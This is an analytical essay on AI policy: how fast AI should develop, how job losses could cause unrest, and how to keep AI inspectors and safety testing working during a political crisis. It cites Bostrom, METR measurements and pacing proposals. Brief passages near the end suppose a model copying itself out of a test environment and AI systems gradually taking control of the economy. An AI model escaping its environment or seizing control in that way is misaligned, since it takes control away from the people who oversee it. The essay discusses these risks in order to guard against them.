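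Political instability could disrupt the planned pause. The company or government with the new system would have to hold it back, despite its enormous value, while rivals were catching up and voters were possibly losing their jobs. Bostrom accepts that systems close to AGI could disrupt politics or raise the stakes between countries enough to start a major war. In his model, these dangers shorten the best pause because they make waiting more deadly. A short pause may then be the right choice, but still lead to a worse outcome than reaching the same point with calm politics and more time.

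Bostrom also lists ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Several of them would cause the instability that a slowdown is supposed to prevent:

- A pause leads to a recession. People lose hope of growth, see politics as a fight over a fixed amount of wealth, and become more hostile to one another.
- Campaigning radicalises some people, and a few turn to violence. Opinion becomes so polarised that governments can't adopt careful safety rules.
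- Governments build a powerful apparatus to enforce the pause, and use it to control much more than AI.
- An exemption for national security moves the work into the military, where there is less public scrutiny and a greater risk of a coup.

The recession is the most plausible of these. A sudden, indefinite ban could wipe out the profits that lenders to AI companies are counting on and set off a financial crash. A rule that delayed each model by a few months would be much less likely to cause a crash, especially if companies knew about it years in advance.

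The other items on the list are harder to assess. Bostrom calls them plausible but attaches no probabilities, and he says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. Rapid development could also radicalise people by taking their jobs, and a government racing against a rival also has reasons to move AI work into the military. Repression is a serious concern under an indefinite worldwide ban, but much less so under rules that apply to a handful of companies with very large data centres.

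### Objections to Bostrom

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds Bostrom's argument reckless, mainly because it ignores future generations, which Bostrom emphasised in his earlier work. When a person dies of old age, others go on living, but a failed launch could leave nobody alive. If people want to protect humanity as a whole, the relevant background risk is the chance that humanity ends, not the death rate of individuals. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, the best wait in the earlier table was at least 18 years.

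Bostrom says that he considers only existing people and leaves the wider analysis for later. Häggström calls this a way of avoiding responsibility for the conclusion, because policymakers may remember the advice to hurry and forget the assumption behind it.

Häggström also thinks most existing people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for the prospect of living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, but many people care about their children's future and about what happens after their own death. Bostrom's totals of life-years mostly leave those wishes out. Bostrom does discuss concern for relatives, but he thinks it roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want slower AI development for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren may want it faster for their grandparents' sake.

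Häggström's third objection is that a launch would expose everyone on Earth to the risk without their consent. He thinks developers should first have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Nobody has a procedure for obtaining that support, and billions of people live under governments that would not allow a free vote. But if governments let a few companies launch a system that most people opposed, citizens could have little reason to accept those governments' authority, which could add to instability even if the launch went well.

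Economic distress might change who favours faster AI development. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a risky launch and more to gain, so they should prefer an earlier one. By this reasoning, mass unemployment would give millions of people a reason to favour speed. But they seem unlikely to push for it politically, because they would have to trust the makers of the AI that replaced them to share the benefits.

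### Growth as a source of safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner made an argument for speed in 2020 that does not depend on curing ageing, and later developed it with Philip Trammell in *Existential Risk and Growth*. Dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons already exist, so stopping growth would leave people exposed to them indefinitely. As people get richer, they also become more willing to pay for safety, because an extra holiday matters less to them compared with staying alive. Humanity may therefore be in what Bostrom summarises as a "time of perils", able to build terrible weapons but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could shorten that period.

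Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dangerous period ends when average income has doubled. At 2% growth, doubling takes 35 years, and a 0.5% yearly risk of catastrophe adds up to 16% over that time. At 4% growth, it takes just under 18 years. Even if the faster growth raised the yearly risk to 0.8%, the total would be 13%.

This mechanism depends on a government spending new wealth on safety. If AI made a country rich while leaving many of its voters without work, those voters might want the money spent on income support first. A legislature that couldn't pass a budget wouldn't spend any of it on safety. Instability could therefore break the link between growth and safety when growth was fastest. The argument is also weaker for dangers that come from moving fast, such as when a developer skips tests to beat a competitor.

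The economist Charles Jones reached a more mixed conclusion in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), where he considers how long a society should run AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value to people. If it loses value quickly, extra growth isn't worth much risk. But if AI also reduces deaths from disease, as Bostrom hopes, much more risk is acceptable.

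### The economics of gradual automation

The main economic arguments for going slowly concern workers. In *Optimal Gradualism* (2022), Nils Lehr and Pascual Restrepo study how shocks such as new technology and Chinese imports affect workers who need time to change jobs. A gradual shock does less harm because some workers can move before their old jobs disappear. Lehr and Restrepo show that a government can improve welfare by taxing the new technology temporarily and lowering the tax as workers adjust, which delays full adoption without preventing it.

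Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, in *Inefficient Automation*, explain why employers would automate too fast if left alone. Suppose an office clerk who is replaced could earn a good salary after two years of retraining. She could get through those years without much hardship if she could borrow against that salary, but banks rarely lend on such terms, so she has to cut her spending sharply. Her employer saves the same amount by replacing her whether or not she can borrow, so it has no reason to consider her hardship. Beraja and Zorzi find that a government without good enough ways to help her should slow automation down, even if it doesn't care about inequality.

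In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman add a reason related to misuse. Society learns about a new technology's dangers over time, and companies that have adopted it may find it hard to go back. It is therefore better to adopt it slowly at first and speed up if no serious problems appear. When the possible damage grows with the technology's power, faster improvement can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. For example, a hospital that tries an AI system in one department can find its faults before every department depends on it.

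A government that can support displaced workers directly, through loans or generous unemployment pay, has much less reason to delay automation, and employers can then use cheaper methods at once. A tax on automation is also hard to apply to AI, because the same program may help one lawyer work faster and replace another. Companies could lose business to competitors in countries without the tax. A government in crisis might also abolish the tax early to please employers, or keep it permanently because it needs the money.

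The models may nevertheless understate the case for going slowly. They include lost income and, in Acemoglu and Lensman's case, damage from misuse, but not the possibility that mass layoffs lead to riots or weaken the state. Employers don't pay for that damage either, so if dislocation does make a catastrophe more likely, the best tax would be higher than these economists calculate.

### Proposals to pace frontier AI

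Slowing the use of AI in offices does not directly slow the development of more capable models. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to create tools that could "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. Their support carries some weight because they know the industry and many would lose money if it slowed down. But they asked for the ability to slow development, and having that ability would not commit anyone to using it.

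Amodei went further in the autumn in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejects stopping or pausing AI as infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great and that developers can build it safely. But he wants to go slowly enough to get through what he calls the most treacherous part of the journey. His outline for a law has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators stationed inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole.

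He suggests, among other things, waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a developer would otherwise produce such a model every six months, a 90-day wait would stretch each cycle to nine months, so two years of progress would take three. The effect would be smaller if staff could do useful work on the next model during the wait.

David Sacks, who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford auditors and lawyers that a smaller company can't. It also already has evaluators on its premises, so a law requiring them would cost it little. A slowdown that applied to everyone could also preserve its lead.

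However, the objection is much stronger against some of the five elements than others. A speed limit on the most powerful models would restrict Anthropic and its largest competitors but barely affect small companies without such models. Congress could also exempt smaller developers and have an independent agency write the tests. Amodei's interest in the outcome is a good reason to examine the details, but it doesn't show that a slower pace would be unsafe.

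The politics are unpromising for now. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have met with a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Leaders of the new Democratic majority in Congress have joined calls for a bill, but *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) notes that Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Pacing would also require a government that can read risk assessments, station inspectors and enforce a wait. If instability had already weakened the government, such a law could fail to slow anyone down.

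Foreign competition limits any slowdown by one country. Bostrom writes that it is unclear which developer is ahead and that any lead is a few months. A developer with a six-month lead would use it up after two 90-day waits unless its rivals waited too. Bostrom finds a pause by the leading company attractive because it would end when a competitor caught up and so couldn't become permanent. The United States would need China's cooperation for a longer slowdown. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help build trust, but it wouldn't limit what either country develops.

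### Slowing diffusion or slowing the frontier

The arguments about workers and the arguments about launch risk support different policies. Job losses depend mainly on how widely employers adopt AI, whereas launch risk depends mainly on frontier AI and how well people have tested it. Even if developers stopped training new models, employers could spend years finding uses for existing ones.

| Policy | Job losses | Launch risk |
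|---|---|---|
| Slow diffusion only | Fewer each year | Changes little |
| Slow frontier AI only | Continue as employers adopt existing models, but may level off sooner | Falls if people use the time to improve safety |
| Slow both | Fewer each year, unless AI companies crash | Falls if people use the time to improve safety |
| Speed up diffusion and slow frontier AI | Come sooner | Falls, and people gain experience with weaker models |

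Economic instability and the pace of AI development are connected through money. Bostrom points out that laws making it harder to lay off workers would probably slow AI progress a little, because developers would earn less from their products, although a well-funded developer could respond by doing more research. A labour movement strong enough to win a ban on advanced research would also slow the frontier, though it might take severe job losses for a movement to become that strong.

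Slowing only frontier AI could make the critical window open during the worst unrest over jobs. Suppose, using invented dates, that at today's pace the window would open in 2029 and the unrest would be at its worst from 2031 to 2034. If frontier AI were delayed by three years, the window would open in 2032, during the worst unrest. If governments delayed diffusion by three years as well, the worst unrest would run from 2034 to 2037, and the window would again open two years before it.

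This example makes the problem look more certain than it is. Slower frontier progress would also mean weaker models in offices, and so fewer job losses by 2032. The critical window could last for many years and so overlap with the unrest under either policy. But a government that delays frontier AI should at least consider what the country will be like when the delay ends. Income support and a gradual spread of automation could make the extra years calmer and therefore more useful for safety.

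### Whether dangerous AI could arrive before mass unrest

Anton Leicht's argument about timing assumes that AI disrupts the economy before the most dangerous systems arrive. Recent measurements of AI progress make the opposite order more plausible. In the METR study *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the "time horizon" of AI models is doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued for another year, it would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

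In a second METR investigation, a small team examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees over 11 weeks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

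This kind of progress can happen inside a company without spreading through the economy, so it won't show up in unemployment statistics. The public may not see the models either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is much clearer once the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. He writes that, by a naive extrapolation, AI may be less than a year from improving itself without human help, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could run into an obstacle.

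METR's central estimate is that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, but the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The central estimate falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, so this weakness could hold back full automation.

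Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI does far worse on real work than on benchmarks. He takes the length of tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, and compares forecasts based on METR's measurements with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The forecast lengths were 33 times OpenAI's actual figure and 41 times Google's. At METR's rate of doubling, a factor of 33 is only about a year and a half of progress, though the delay would be longer if Naam is right that the gap is growing.

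Automated research might also fail to produce a sudden leap to superintelligence. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he previously thought, but he is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. Anthropic's twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any large gain from AI researchers, but such a shortage could still appear later.

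Today's models may not yet be dangerous enough to open the critical window. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

American unemployment is still low, and most economists expect only a modest rise by 2030 even if AI progress is rapid. Political unrest caused by mass job loss would probably take longer still, since people would first have to lose their jobs, run down their savings and find leaders. A crash in AI investment could cause instability sooner, and democratic erosion has already begun. But on present evidence, the most dangerous models may well arrive before mass automation has changed politics much.

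If they do, slowing office adoption of AI would do little to protect people in the first dangerous years. Slowing frontier AI development could protect them much more, provided that researchers and inspectors used the extra time well and that job losses did not lead to serious unrest before that time ran out.

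## What could keep oversight working through a period of unrest

Governments can prepare for unrest even if they can't agree on how fast AI should develop. The table shows which step between economic shock and catastrophe each measure targets. The costs are rough estimates for the United States.

| Measure | Link it acts on | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic unemployment support | Shock to unrest | About $90 billion if unemployment rises by two points, little otherwise |
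| Data on AI use and job losses | Shock to unrest | Tens of millions of dollars |
| Secure funding and staff for AI inspectors | Unrest to weaker oversight | About $84 million |
| Laws and triggers agreed in advance | Unrest to weaker oversight | A few million dollars, plus the cost of false alarms |
| Resilience, such as vaccines and secure software | Weaker oversight to catastrophe | Billions of dollars |

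### Income support that starts automatically

If a law ties benefits to the unemployment rate, payments can rise without a vote, even when the legislature is deadlocked. In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill that would do this. Benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, compared with a current standard of up to 26 weeks (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). If another 3.4 million people each collected $500 a week for a year, the additional benefits would cost an estimated $90 billion.

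The 8.5% threshold is high, since Andrew Hall expects a backlash at about 6%. A trigger based on the share of 25- to 54-year-olds who have jobs would also count people who stop looking for work, and population ageing would hardly affect it.

In Ponticelli and Voth's study of European austerity, deep spending cuts led to the most unrest. The study counted incidents that the *New York Times* reported in 24 countries. In years when public spending rose, the average country had fewer than 1.4 incidents. Moderate cuts made no difference, but countries that cut spending by more than 3% of GDP had 2.7 incidents a year, and those that cut it by 5% or more had about four. Tax rises had little effect.

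Recessions mattered less than spending cuts. For a country of ten million people whose economy shrinks by 2%, the model predicts 0.1 incidents a year if the government cuts spending by 1% of GDP, and 0.7 if it cuts spending by 10% of GDP. If the economy shrinks by 10% and the government cuts spending by only 1% of GDP, the model predicts fewer than 0.3.

A crisis can cause both budget cuts and unrest, so Ponticelli and Voth also looked for cuts that had another cause. Because governments tend to copy their neighbours, Ponticelli and Voth isolated the part of each country's cuts that its neighbours' earlier budgets predicted, leaving out neighbours that had unrest themselves. They estimated that an extra cut of 2.5% of GDP led to 1.7 more incidents per ten million people, about ten times the estimate from the simple comparison. They suggest that the simple estimate is too low because politicians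 avoid cuts when they expect trouble. The larger estimate is uncertain, though, because neighbours' budgets predict a country's cuts only moderately well.

The published paper finds the effect only in democracies, but an earlier version by Ponticelli and Voth found similar effects in autocracies. The earlier version also reported less unrest where parliaments and courts constrained the executive, but that finding now looks less certain.

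*Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (Fetzer, 2018) studies the benefit cuts that Britain's coalition government began in 2010. The cuts cost the average working-age adult £914 a year in Blackpool and £177 in the City of London. Fetzer compares districts before and after 2010 and estimates that the cuts raised the vote share of the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which campaigned to leave the EU, by 3.5 to 11.9 percentage points, depending on the election.

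A survey that followed about 40,000 households also supports this. After the cut took effect, people who lost a benefit became more likely to support UKIP and to say that public officials did not care. Fetzer concludes that without the cuts, Britain might have voted to stay in the EU. He calls the link causal in the working paper but a "significant association" in the version published in 2019.

Fetzer's results are also the best evidence here on lasting job loss. The earnings of people with few qualifications had been falling behind for years, but until 2010 rising benefits made up the difference. UKIP gained in the areas with the weakest economies only after benefits stopped doing so. Income support may therefore contain the political effects of a long decline while the payments last.

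However, both studies measure the effects of cutting support, which may differ from the effects of offering it to someone who has lost a career. Ponticelli and Voth found about as much unrest after moderate cuts as after spending increases, so avoiding deep cuts may matter more than adding new benefits. Support also helps whichever government provides it. Fetzer cites research showing that conspicuous spending on motorways helped Hitler win and keep power.

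Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that unemployment insurance is meant to replace income temporarily, not to support workers through a lasting change in the economy. If no suitable jobs appeared within a year, Wyden's bill would only postpone the hardship. The delay could still help if the critical window were short.

Trade Adjustment Assistance gave retraining and extra benefits to American workers who could show that they had lost their jobs because of imports, but Equitable Growth (2026) describes US efforts to help such workers as largely unsuccessful. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* concludes that Congress should repair ordinary unemployment insurance instead of creating a version of that scheme for programmers. Workers would then not have to prove that they lost their jobs because of AI,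 which they often cannot do.

Leicht thinks that even a generous basic income would not restore the bargaining power of people whose work nobody needs, and that Americans would turn against it when opponents told them they would be paying for other people.

The Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) describes a bill that would tax the AI industry to pay for training and a stronger safety net. The finding that tax rises cause little unrest is encouraging for this approach. But if AI investment crashed, the tax would raise much less just when workers needed the money. Congress has also been slow to act. The Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden, Bennet, Beyer Introduce Bicameral Bill to Overhaul Unemployment Insurance* (2023) describes an earlier bill, not yet law, that would tie extra weeks of benefits to economic conditions.

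### What AI companies can offer

Hall argues in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* that AI companies should concentrate on measurement. They could publish data on how customers use their models and which jobs are disappearing, so that workers and politicians know what they are bargaining over. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some usage data. Hall also suggests promises that take effect only if unemployment reaches an agreed level, such as a commitment to share profits with people who have lost their jobs.

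Usage data alone cannot show job losses. If a law firm starts drafting its contracts with AI, the developer's records look the same whether the firm dismisses two lawyers or takes on more clients. Government statisticians would need to combine usage data with payroll or tax records, and Hall agrees that governments must improve their own measurements. A company that owed money once job losses passed a threshold would also have a reason to undercount them, so someone else should count them.

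Better data could make the backlash come sooner by giving people clear evidence that AI is to blame for the losses. But if AI had caused few of them, the same data could prevent a panic.

Besides publishing data, AI companies have proposed policies for handling economic disruption. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggests sharing the gains from AI through measures such as a public wealth fund and a 32-hour working week at full pay. According to Brave New Coin's *OpenAI calls for New Deal-scale policy overhaul to prepare America for superintelligence*, the proposals would also automatically expand unemployment benefits, wage insurance and cash assistance when measures of displacement crossed set thresholds. Anthropic says it would support rules to manage the pace of displacement if disruption outran the economy's ability to adapt, provided the rules applied to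 every firm.

Hall gives three reasons why a social contract designed by the companies would fail:

- People win such settlements through conflict. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal while strikers and populists such as Huey Long were demanding something more radical.
- The companies lack legitimacy. They would be causing the disruption and hoping to keep their position afterwards, so the public would probably treat their plan as an opening offer.
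- Demands would soon outgrow the offer. Some Democrats already want rent control and state-run grocery shops, and after mass layoffs voters might demand bans on AI in whole industries.

The first reason has a large exception outside the United States. In the 1880s Otto von Bismarck introduced health insurance, accident insurance and pensions in Germany, partly to draw workers away from the socialists. The programmes still exist in changed form. But the socialists kept gaining votes and were the largest party in parliament by 1912, which supports Hall's third reason. An AI company also lacks the power Bismarck's government had to tax and legislate, so it can only make promises.

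According to Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026), OpenAI's ideas would become politically viable only after disruption severe enough to scramble American political coalitions, but automatic support is most useful if it becomes law before that disruption.

### Protecting the inspectors

Protecting AI inspectors would cost far less than supporting displaced workers. The Institute for Progress estimates that fully funding CAISI, the American testing centre, would cost $84 million a year, or about $420 million over five years. Congress already funds veterans' hospitals a year ahead, which keeps them open during shutdowns. If it did the same for CAISI, an official there would be at work during a shutdown to read an email about a dangerous virus.

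An agency's leaders can halt its work even when its funding is secure. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its budget from the Federal Reserve, so it does not depend on a yearly vote in Congress. In February 2025, its acting director told the staff to stop work and declined the next payment from the Federal Reserve.

Fixed terms are meant to solve this problem, but they have become weak in the United States. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission long before his five-year term ended. The ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* has since made such dismissals easier, though the Supreme Court had earlier suggested that the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve for up to 14 years, is a special case. Congress could give the head of an AI agency a long term, but a president could probably ignore it. Fixed terms would offer more protection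 in countries where courts enforce them.

A law could also specify which work must continue during a government shutdown. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran out of money in October 2013, it sent home more than 90% of its staff but kept its resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Congress could declare that testing unreleased frontier models protects human life, so government lawyers would not have to settle that question during an emergency. A permanent duty team of ten people would cost perhaps $3 million a year.

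The same law could name several deputies, in order of succession, with authority to recall testers and ask a developer to delay a release. This would have helped CAISI when its leadership changed rapidly in 2026. It would help less against a president who wanted to suppress a result, because the president could dismiss the deputies too.

Foreign governments could provide backup oversight, much as the United States helped secure Russian weapons under the Nunn-Lugar programme. The British AI Security Institute already tests American models, and the two governments could agree in advance that the institute would take urgent cases whenever CAISI was closed. This would cost almost nothing. The main doubt is whether the unpublished American testing framework allows developers to share models with foreign governments.

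The strongest evidence for insulating an agency from political pressure comes from central banks. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, without slower growth or higher unemployment. This is only a correlation, and countries that dislike inflation may choose independent banks. Voters can also tell when a central bank is failing because inflation is easy to measure, but they have no similar measure of whether an AI inspector is too strict or too lenient.

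Insulated agencies can also lose democratic consent. If unelected officials blocked a model that an elected president wanted, and could not show the public their evidence without helping someone build a weapon, many voters would call the decision an abuse of power. During a legitimacy crisis, such a dispute could turn people against the inspectors as well. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislatures should delegate only where they can set a clear goal, and should keep large choices about values.

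A compromise would be to protect testing from political interference but leave the final decision to elected politicians. Inspectors could, for example, stop a release for 30 days, after which it would go ahead unless a minister extended the order. A minister who let the order lapse would have to answer for doing so. But this arrangement would fail if the minister were the one undermining oversight.

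### Deciding before the crisis

Hall wants researchers to draft and test policies years ahead, because nobody has time to do it in a panic. He draws on Douglass North and Barry Weingast, who studied how institutions built in calm periods can constrain governments in turbulent ones.

Drafting a law before a crisis can help a government pass it quickly, even if the crisis differs from the one it planned for. After a 2016 exercise that simulated an influenza pandemic, British officials drafted an emergency bill. They adapted it for the coronavirus in March 2020, and Parliament passed it six days after its introduction. But members of Parliament had very little time to examine the powers they were granting, so a prepared AI law would need public debate beforehand and an expiry date.

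Leicht doubts that anyone can write good policy for superintelligence yet, and thinks most past attempts turned out not to apply. His objection is strongest against technical details, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a model, which better algorithms can make obsolete. Rules about who can order a halt, how long it lasts and who reviews it should stay useful longer.

Stock exchanges agree in advance on what will halt trading. American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7%, so nobody has to decide during a panic whether the fall is serious enough. A similar trigger for AI could halt a training run if a model helped untrained people make a pathogen or copied itself out of a test environment. Companies can also pause training voluntarily. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, reported in September that OpenAI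 had paused training for a second time since July. A legal trigger would matter most when a company under financial pressure didn't want to stop.

Unlike a share index, a safety test can be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones. If every flag led to a halt, developers would have to halt 18 dangerous models and 49 safe ones, so almost three-quarters of the halts would be mistakes. If a second, independent test of the same accuracy also had to flag a model before it was halted, the rule would stop about 16 dangerous models and only two or three safe ones, but about four dangerous models would get through instead of two. Developers might accept the second rule more readily, and a government would find it easier to defend.

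Leicht would put more effort into preparing the people who will make the decisions. He wants AI experts to take government jobs and keep politicians well informed, which costs little but does not help if a new government dismisses the experts. He also wants political parties and trade unions to start working on job losses before the issue becomes partisan. To make a rescue package easier to pass, he suggests combining measures, such as limits on automation and support for AI that assists workers. He would also identify industries that could employ displaced workers, such as manufacturing, and support them in advance. However, governments often choose such industries badly, and AI may replace workers there too.

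His proposal for wide international access to frontier AI addresses the danger of war, because countries that share in the benefits have less reason to fear a rival's lead. But wide access also gives more people the means to misuse the technology. Sharing AI services that the developer can monitor and withdraw would be safer than sharing the models themselves.

### Institutional reform and resilience

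In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a broader case for preparing society. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on the technology. They see existing institutions as an important source of stability but in need of serious reform, and they criticise people who treat preserving the status quo as a goal in itself.

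Long terms and guaranteed budgets insulate an agency from political pressure, but they can also make it harder to reform an agency that has stopped doing its job well. To allow for reform, a legislature could fund an AI inspectorate for five years and require an outside review in the fourth, but if the review came during a political crisis, opponents could use it to close the inspectorate.

Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and they also want it to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that society can rely on making each model safe or keeping it away from dangerous people. Resilience would limit the harm when those defences fail. For example, companies that make DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences, hospitals could filter their air, and power companies could keep manual controls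 in case their computers fail.

In the four-link calculation, which used invented numbers, the total risk of catastrophe was 5.3%, of which unrest contributed 0.3 percentage points. Halving the chance that an economic shock leads to unrest would remove 0.15 points. Halving the chance of catastrophe both when oversight holds and when it fails would remove 2.65 points, because resilience also helps in countries that stay calm. This is a reason to favour resilience only if it can achieve a similar proportional reduction at a reasonable cost, which nobody has established.

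Some of these defences would keep working while a government was in trouble. Air filters and corrected software, for example, still work during a shutdown, although somebody eventually has to maintain them. Stockpiles are more fragile. The United States used about 85 million protective masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic, did not replace most of them, and ran short in 2020.

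Resilience protects against some dangers much better than others. Vaccines and filters would reduce deaths from an engineered disease, whether a terrorist or an AI system released it. They would do very little against a president who used loyal AI to seize power, or against AI systems that had gradually taken control of the economy.
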